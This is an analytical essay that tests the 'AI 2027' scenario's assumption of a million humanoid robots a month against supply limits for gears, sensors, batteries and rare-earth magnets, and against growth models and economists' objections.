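| EYOU, China (complete joints) | 95,000 sold in 2025 | Over 1 million in 2026 |
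| Schaeffler, Germany | | Strain wave gears from 2027 |

With these expansions, the first three companies could make about 5.9 million gears a year, roughly 1.3 times their present capacity. That would be enough for 490,000 humanoids a year at 12 gears each, or 4 percent of the AI 2027 rate.

The industry will do more than published plans show, because new companies keep joining and established ones have reason to expand. *Harmonic Drive Systems* (finanzen.at, 2026) reported that the company's sales in July to September 2026 were 35.6 percent higher than a year earlier. According to Liao's *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (2026), the Taiwanese planetary reducer maker Apex Dynamics reported double-digit profit growth for the first half of the year, led by reducers. EYOU's target would be a more than tenfold rise in one year, but a million joints would be enough for only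 33,000 to 40,000 humanoids by Schaeffler's count of joints per robot.

Forecasters also expect fast growth, though far less than the scenario needs. China Insights Consultancy, quoted by Global Times, expects Chinese shipments of strain wave gears for robots to rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. If all of those gears went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 1.7 million robots that year. Making a million humanoids a month would take 144 million gears a year, which shipments would reach in about 2034 at the same growth rate.

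Whether a surge in orders could speed this up depends on how hard reducers are to make. Denain and Rivière are not very worried, because reducers need accuracy in micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and can be made without clean rooms. They also point out that Chinese makers accept low margins, invest aggressively and are close to their customers. McKinsey considers strain wave gears structurally harder to scale than electronics, because each line needs special tools and measuring equipment and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

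According to McKinsey, suppliers have little reason to build dedicated lines while orders are small, and robot makers can't promise large volumes for years ahead. A government could remove that obstacle with guaranteed orders. At Leaderdrive's cost of about 1.4 billion yuan ($210 million) per project, making the extra strain wave gears for 12 million humanoids a year would take about 140 projects and $29 billion, a small fraction of the trillions that Wall Street invests in the scenario.

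The time needed to build parts plants is harder to reduce. Leaderdrive originally allowed about two years for its plant, longer than an assembly plant takes in China, although it had no urgent need to build faster. New manufacturing methods might help. Schaeffler plans to press gears into shape in seconds instead of cutting them from metal, which would lower production costs by 25 percent and use up to 75 percent less material, according to Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo*. Production starts in 2027, so the method is still unproven at volume.

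### Screws, sensors and motors

Several other parts would run short. The table again shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Humanoids a year at most | Growth needed for 12 million | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold | 3.3 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold | 3.3 |
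| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold | 3.0 |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million each | 4.8-fold | 2.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3.2-fold | 1.7 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

Denain and Rivière think these ceilings are probably too low because public data on the parts are scarce. Supplies of cameras, bearings and wiring are far from limiting production. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras.

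A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push or pull. Its threaded rollers touch the shaft over a larger area than the balls in an ordinary ball screw, so it can carry heavier loads. According to Impact Lab's *The Hidden Hardware Powering the Humanoid Revolution* (2025), Optimus has four in its calves, and they cost $1,350 to $2,700 each. That adds up to $5,400 to $10,800 per robot, while Todd expects a whole mass-produced humanoid to cost $10,000, so makers have to lower the price as well as raise output.

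New companies are entering the roller screw business. Shanghai Beite Technology, a former car parts maker, announced a 1.85 billion yuan ($260 million) plant in 2024. Leaderdrive's machining yield on roller screws has reached 80 percent, so about one in five still fails. Grinding also limits output of robot screws. A team at Xiangtan University is studying how to cut hardened ball screws on a lathe instead, according to Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research*, but the work is still in the laboratory.

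Torque sensors measure how hard a joint is pushing. McKinsey rates the six-axis kind as a high risk because only a few specialists make them, each one needs careful calibration, and car makers' supply chains are of little help. Designers may be able to do without some of them. The South Korean company HIGEN RNM claims that its joints can estimate outside forces from the motor current and two encoders, the sensors that measure a joint's position (KultureGeek's *HIGEN RNM veut accélérer les réflexes des robots humanoïdes avec ses actionneurs* describes the design). That would replace one scarce part with more of another, since encoders have the same supply ceiling as torque sensors.

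Touch sensors for the hands have a different problem, which is wear. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that it was hard to find ones that don't break after a few thousand cycles, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. AgiBot's robot at Longcheer did 2,283 tasks in one eight-hour run, so a sensor that breaks that soon might last a couple of shifts. Factories would need spares as well as sensors for new robots.

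Motors are the least worrying item in the table. Electric cars, factory machines and consumer electronics already use them in huge numbers, and McKinsey puts them in its low-risk group.

### Batteries and lithium

One objection to robots in the millions is that their batteries would use too much lithium. A typical humanoid carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of battery, according to CSET, so 12 million would need:

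12 million × 2 to 4 kWh = 24 to 48 million kWh

The world makes about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, and the robots would use 1.2 to 2.4 percent of that. At the top of the range, they would use as much battery capacity as 800,000 electric cars with 60 kWh packs. Robots that work 20 hours a day would wear out batteries faster than cars do, but even three packs per robot in the first year would take 4 to 7 percent of world output.

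Battery supply would become a serious problem only at far larger numbers. A billion humanoids a year would need 2 to 4 billion kWh of batteries, or one to two times the battery industry's current annual output.

### Magnets and export controls

A robot's arm has room only for small motors, and making them strong enough takes permanent magnets made with rare earths. China does about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. For a robot programme outside China, the Chinese government's power to refuse exports is a bigger danger than a shortage of ore.

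China has two sets of export controls. The first, in force since April 2025, requires exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium needed for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The second, from October 2025, added five more elements and covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, along with some lithium battery technology. China suspended it for a year after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

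Musk said the curbs set Tesla's Optimus back by two or three months and left the company with "robots with no arms", and he now wants to make every part domestically. In the meantime, Tesla is still buying from China. In September 2026 it approved the Chinese companies Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as suppliers for mass production of Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

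In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese zones expand as rivals. A delay of two or three months would use up half the American zones' time, and a full embargo could delay them far longer. The Chinese zones would have magnets but might lack other parts. China's robot industry imported about 70 percent of its precision actuators and 90 percent of its ball screws, mainly from Japan and Europe, according to the newsletter The Body Problem's summary of a November 2025 assessment by a US congressional commission.

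Chinese humanoid makers now say they depend much less on imported parts. In *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by Sputnik, an executive at a Shenzhen company said it buys more than 90 percent of its key parts in China. Both figures could be right, since the import figure covers a whole industry and the executive's covers one company's robots in 2026. The import figure is probably the better guide to a sudden expansion, when buyers would want the most precise parts in quantities that domestic suppliers have never made.

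### What the constraints allow by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine factories and reducers in one estimate. They assume the same demand shock at the end of 2027 as in their wartime comparison, and that money is no obstacle. In this scenario, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed production.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Share of the AI 2027 rate | Denain and Rivière's view |
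|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | 13–25% | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | 42–83% | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories finish on time |
| Over 15 million | Over 125% | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The AI 2027 rate of 12 million a year falls between the last two rows, near the top of what they think reducers could support. They expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under normal business conditions, and to grow 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock. Making 12 million humanoids a year would require 24-fold growth, which over three years means nearly tripling output every year. That is faster than American fighter production grew in World War II but slower than tank production.

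The 10- to 30-fold figure is the least certain step, and reducer makers have not yet published plans for anything close to it. Even the doubling by 2028 exceeds the combined plans announced by the three largest strain wave makers, though their sales growth makes it believable.

The estimate is also for a simple robot. If buyers wanted hands like those of Optimus, the same number of reducers would be enough for at most a third as many robots. The estimate assumes that other users of reducers give up supply to humanoid makers, and that borders stay open to parts and magnets.

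The scenario leaves much less time than Denain and Rivière do. If reducer output doubled by the end of 2028, it would support about a million humanoids a year, or 83,000 a month. That is a twelfth of what the zones are supposed to make by then. A later start would help, but if the emergency began in 2030, after reducer output had quadrupled, the industry would still need another 2.6 doublings to supply 12 million humanoids a year.

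Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion, without robots helping to build more robots. They expect such robots to speed up the expansion eventually, but only after the first few waves of production.

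## How much AI could shorten the ramp

The estimates so far of how fast robot output could grow are based on industries that people run. *AI 2027* instead assumes AI managers in 2028 and, soon afterwards, robots that build more robots.

### Forethought's three phases

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that the build-up could be fast. The paper divides it into three phases.

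1. AI-directed human labour: people still do the physical work, but AI tells them what to do. Forethought argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Fully autonomous robot factories: robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology and full automation of cognitive labour, Forethought estimates that factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year.
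3. Nanotechnology: very small machines build structures up to the limits that physics allows.

The zones in *AI 2027* are in the first phase when they reach a million robots a month. Forethought's earlier report, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), predicts a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. AIs could shorten that period by designing the robots and managing the workers. The AI Futures Project basically agrees with that report's account of the industrial explosion.

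A tenfold gain over three years is one doubling every 11 months, which is slower than humanoid output has grown recently. The claim is bold because it covers all physical output, including steel and buildings, which normally take decades to double. American combat aircraft output grew 26-fold in four years of war, but aircraft makers could take workers and metal from other industries, which a whole economy can't do.

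The first phase would help robot production mainly with parts. If reducer output also grew tenfold, it would be enough for about 5 million simple humanoids a year, or 42 percent of the AI 2027 rate.

### Where a one-year doubling time comes from

The car-plant argument in *AI 2027*, that a factory makes its own weight in cars in under five months, leaves out the mills, mines and power stations behind the plant. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on growth after full automation, fills that gap with the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The method has three steps:

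1. Assume that every industry keeps its present techniques, except that robots and AI do the work people do now.
2. Work out how much equipment and material each industry needs to make one more unit of its product.
3. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when the economy reinvests its whole surplus.

A simplified case shows how the result becomes a doubling time. Suppose that every $100 of factories, mines and robots makes $56 of new factories, mines and robots a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest all of it, the total grows at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year:

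doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.24 years, or 15 months

The 0.56 figure is the series' own estimate, assuming realistic robot costs and present factory hours. Running everything around the clock raises it to 0.79, a doubling time of 10 or 11 months, while making robot labour free raises it only to 0.61. Working hours therefore matter much more than the price of robots.

On these figures, the whole chain takes two to three times as long to copy itself as a car plant takes to make its weight in cars. AI Frontiers also uses the input-output tables and estimates that physical output would double roughly every year. Both results support Forethought's estimate, but they aren't independent of each other, since they use the same kind of data and the same assumption of full automation.

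*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time could fall further, to four to eight months, if industries also used cheaper, short-lived equipment and made each product by the cheapest method from any period since 1947.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point to even shorter doubling times in biology, where some plant and insect populations double in weeks. *AI 2027* describes a robot economy that might eventually resemble algae doubling twice a day. Such machines could matter in the scenario's later years, but its million robots a month in 2028 come from converted factories.

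### Getting from today's economy to that growth rate

An economy can double every year only if it already makes the right things, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take with a simple formula. Investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a robot sector, which grows at rate *g* by reinvesting its own output. If each dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of equipment, total output doubles after

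T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ s)

About 13 percent of US GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. If all of that went to the robot sector, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1 percent, it would double in about twelve. The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the share, so even a very large cut in investment adds only a few years.

A fuller version of the calculation covers 71 industries and holds consumption at today's level. Energy is the slowest of the industries that growth depends on, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. The table counts years from full automation.

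| Assumption | Doubling time at full speed | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 15 months | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots at a realistic cost | 16 months | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with everything running around the clock | 12 months | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times don't include the delay between paying for a factory and using it. Allowing an average of four to six months for construction and installation raises the shortest first doubling time from 2.4 years to about four years. Saving more would do little to prevent this, because once the economy saves about 70 percent of its income, the machine-building industries can't expand any faster.

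The number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million around the fourth year, then doubles about once a year. At that point factories would be adding around 14 million a year, slightly more than the AI 2027 rate of a million a month. So even with every job automated from the start, in this calculation it would take about four years to reach that rate. The zones in AI 2027 take about six months.

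Kokotajlo and Lifland expect taking apart or reusing existing equipment to help the zones enormously at first, but the series finds a smaller gain. In its model, letting the planner tear down or reuse existing buildings and machines made energy output double at most a few months sooner. Most equipment is already making things that people need, and much of the other existing capital is housing, which is no use for building factories.

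However, that test concerns the whole economy, and robots are a small part of it. At the series' assumed cost of $30,000 per robot, 12 million robots a year would cost $360 billion, a little over 1 percent of US GDP. A programme that size could take over car plants without waiting for the power supply to double. The AI 2027 rate is therefore much easier to reach than the growth that follows it, but the zones would still have to make or buy the parts.

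### What superintelligent managers might add

In the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Kokotajlo himself guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, a much faster ramp than any of these. He thinks an AI that had studied twenty years of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the blueprints of current robots, might need a week to plan how to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take about six months and bring output to a million robots a year.

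That is a hundredfold increase on the 10,000 a year he started from, or one doubling every four weeks. The following six months would need a thousandfold increase, or one doubling every two and a half weeks. Growth normally slows as an industry gets bigger, so the second half of the estimate is much harder to believe than the first. He doesn't derive the estimate step by step. He says he finds it easier to imagine things going faster than slower, but that he may be biased.

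Even the first half doesn't reach the AI 2027 rate of a million robots a month. Building a million humanoids a year, a twelfth of that rate, would take twice the world's present output of reducers. A hundredfold increase in the late-2026 run rate would bring production to 6.4 million a year, about half the AI 2027 rate.

His main evidence that managers matter is that SpaceX seems to him to work about five times faster than Blue Origin, another rocket company, although both face the same physics and much the same suppliers. He argues that a superintelligence should be at least as far above Elon Musk as Musk is above his typical competitors. The comparison shows that many delays come from decisions rather than materials. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a company that avoids most bad decisions still has to wait for deliveries, and SpaceX may already be near that limit.

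Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past, partly because robots could work on new factories day and night. In the discussion, he found a fivefold gain on wartime speed plausible. The AI Futures Project also uses a factor of five for converting factories, assuming that a million superintelligences run the conversion. The next table applies these factors to the American wartime records. It starts from 450,000 humanoids a year, which the present eight-month trend would give in mid-2028, and shows how many months it would take to reach 12 million a year.

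| Speed compared with wartime | At the pace of US fighters, 1940–1943 | At the pace of US tanks, 1940–1943 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 45 months | 26 months |
| 2 times | 23 months | 13 months |
| 5 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |

The zones have six months. With a fivefold speed-up, they would finish in time at the pace of the tank makers, whose output grew from a very small base, but three months late at the pace of the fighter makers. Todd's range includes both success and a delay of well over a year.

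In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander was sceptical that a superintelligence could ramp up production as fast as the scenario assumes, though he could "only object based on vague heuristics". The Willow Run bomber plant took three years to reach a bomber an hour, and the scenario allows one year for the equivalent. Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. He expects a superintelligence to have all of these, since investors would pay, governments would fear falling behind, and OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

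### Work that resists hurrying

Anyone who accepts that AI would plan brilliantly can still object that some jobs take a fixed time.

Construction is the clearest case, because even the fastest new plants take about as much time to build as the zones have available. The counterargument is that converting existing factories avoids most building work, and that well-directed crews working in shifts could beat today's best times. Conversion helps with assembly halls, but nobody has idle reducer factories to convert.

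Machine tools are less of a problem than they might seem. In the 71-industry calculation, machinery output doubles within months because today's output is tiny compared with what a fast-growing economy would need, and other industries can divert resources to it. However, the calculation assumes installation takes no time, and only a few suppliers make the most precise grinding machines.

Mining could limit the later robot economy, but it hardly affects the ramp to a million robots a month. A year's output at that rate, twelve million robots of 80 kg each, would weigh about a million tons, less than 1 percent of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. Rare-earth magnets are the exception because China can stop exporting them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect robots to open new mines, for example on the seabed, once the zones outgrow ordinary ones.

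Permits matter little inside the zones because the governments waive red tape there. But a waiver in Nevada wouldn't help a gear maker in Japan or Germany. Alexander also thinks the first stage might have to use existing car plants in ordinary cities, or very small zones drawn around them.

Testing may be the hardest part to shorten. If a joint tends to fail after 3,000 hours, finding this out takes four months of continuous running, however skilled the engineer. Engineers can run many joints at once and overload them to make faults appear earlier, but they then have to trust that overloading causes the same faults as normal use. Kokotajlo would accept worse robots. His "minimum viable" humanoid might need to stay plugged in, work at half speed on some tasks and wear out after a year. That would allow an earlier start, but if robots lasted only one year, making 12 million a year would never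 put more than 12 million in service.

### Economists and weak links

Economists who study growth tend to expect far smaller effects from AI. They write about the whole economy rather than the robot count in *AI 2027*, so applying their arguments to robots takes an extra step.

In the best-known version of the argument, by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, production is a chain of tasks, and the "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, hold back everything else. Coey reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that output in their model is only 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Jones also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and semiconductors (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at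 Least*, 2026).

The size of the effect depends on how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones uses a low value, 0.2, and has about 2 percent of tasks a year moving from people to machines. A made-up economy shows how strong the first assumption is. Suppose many equally important tasks go into every product, and AI suddenly does nine-tenths of them for free in unlimited amounts:

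- If every worker stays in the same job, output rises only 1.8-fold.
- If all the workers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, output rises about 18-fold.

Both results use the elasticity of 0.2. In this example, most of the delay is the time people take to change jobs and learn new ones. Forethought's first phase would shorten that time, since an AI could direct a former office worker through each task on a building site.

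Bayesian Investor replies to Jones that the elasticity stops mattering once general-purpose robots can do the remaining tasks, because human labour is then no longer the weak link. The answer therefore depends on when such robots arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar point formally, arguing that even with unlimited computing power, human labour keeps a place in the economy if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. That argument concerns the very long run and doesn't settle whether factories could make 12 million robots first.

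Daron Acemoglu stresses bottlenecks between industries, where slow innovation in one holds back others that need its products. But *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and was sceptical of longer forecasts. The general idea goes back to William Baumol, who wrote in the 1960s about uneven productivity growth across the economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites him against predictions of explosive growth.

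Economists also disagree with one another, as the studies reviewed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) show. William Nordhaus concluded from economic data that growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments and gave even odds of explosive growth by 2100, with great uncertainty. A broad range of models predicts explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. Coey objects that the model in the Jones and Tonetti paper contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. History is a good guide if superintelligence is just another technology like electricity, but *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence is different.

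For robots, the weak-link argument is more useful when applied to a single supply chain than to the whole economy. A shortage of strain wave gears would stop a robot factory even if every other part were free, while slow progress in hospitals and schools wouldn't delay it.

### From a prototype to 100 million robots

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, bases his doubts on robot companies he has followed for years. In an Asterisk discussion with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots. He thinks that period hasn't begun, because today's humanoids lack the hands, endurance and reliability he would require of the prototype.

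Lee's example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. Six years ago they worked well at a university and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not common, and Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. He learned a related lesson from Waymo, whose self-driving software could handle 99 percent of situations ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

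Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be able to sustain themselves without people within ten years, while Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of that within twenty. She asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing follows predictable learning curves once it starts, but said that repairability doesn't. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor won't earn back its cost. Cotra replied that current humanoids mainly lack good brains, so better AI would make the existing bodies useful.

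They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the unwritten experience of people who run machines. Lee said that if every worker in the chip industry vanished, everyone else might need decades to restart the plants from textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects future systems to learn quickly by trial and error. Lee's objection is weaker in the first phase of a ramp, because the experienced workers are still there to ask.

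Lee's position leaves room for a million robots a month. At that rate, factories would make 100 million robots in a little over eight years, which fits inside his 10 to 20 years. He also agreed that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he thought it would take tens of millions of people. The zones in *AI 2027* offer displaced workers very high pay to do much the same job.

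### Robots already building robots

Fanuc has used robots to assemble other Fanuc robots at a plant near Mount Fuji since 2001. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes the plant as fully automated and running day and night. A measurement of the share of working hours that is automated would be more informative than that label, because people still have to design, supply and repair the line.

Fanuc's plant has been running for 25 years without causing explosive growth, and world output of robot arms has recently doubled only about every eight years. One reason is that customers didn't want more robots, so we can't infer from this case how fast such a plant could expand. It does show that automating final assembly isn't enough for robots to build more robots on their own, since the company still needs castings, bearings, chips and buildings.

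The humanoid makers are further behind. Robots from AgiBot, Figure and UBTech have done their best-documented work in other companies' plants, on jobs such as testing tablets and loading sheet metal. Those trials don't show how much of a humanoid other humanoids could build.

Earlier attempts at factories without people went badly. *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) quotes an Economist article describing a General Motors plant where robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers. GM eventually closed it. The Economist also reports that the world has only 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. Naked Capitalism objects that China already has many "dark factories", which run without people. Both can be true, because a small share of highly automated plants barely changes a world average. At the AI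 2027 rate, one year's production would add about 450 robots per 10,000 workers.

### One tenfold gain or a doubling every year

The table uses the late-2026 run rate of 64,000 humanoids a year to compare Forethought's two figures. It is based on the generous assumption that AI began helping in August 2026.

| Path from 64,000 a year | Humanoids a year in August 2029 | Reaches 12 million a year |
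|---|---|---|
| One tenfold gain over three years, then no growth | 640,000 | never |
| Doubling every year | 512,000 | early 2034 |
| Tenfold over three years, then doubling every year | 640,000 | late 2033 |
| Tenfold in one year, then doubling every year | 2.6 million | late 2031 |
| Present trend, doubling every 8 months | 1.4 million | late 2031 |

A single tenfold gain brings humanoid makers to only 5 percent of the AI 2027 rate. If that gain takes three years, it is barely faster than doubling every year. Following it with yearly doubling would reach the AI 2027 rate only about four months sooner than yearly doubling alone. The present trend is faster than either path, if it lasts.

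If both kinds of robot are counted from mid-2028, when the scenario's zones open, Forethought's first phase alone would be enough to reach the AI 2027 rate. On present trends and forecasts, the world would then be making about 450,000 humanoids and 750,000 industrial robots a year. Ten times that total is 12 million a year, or a million a month. If the tenfold gain took three years, robot makers would reach that rate in mid-2031. The zones would have to achieve the same gain in six months.
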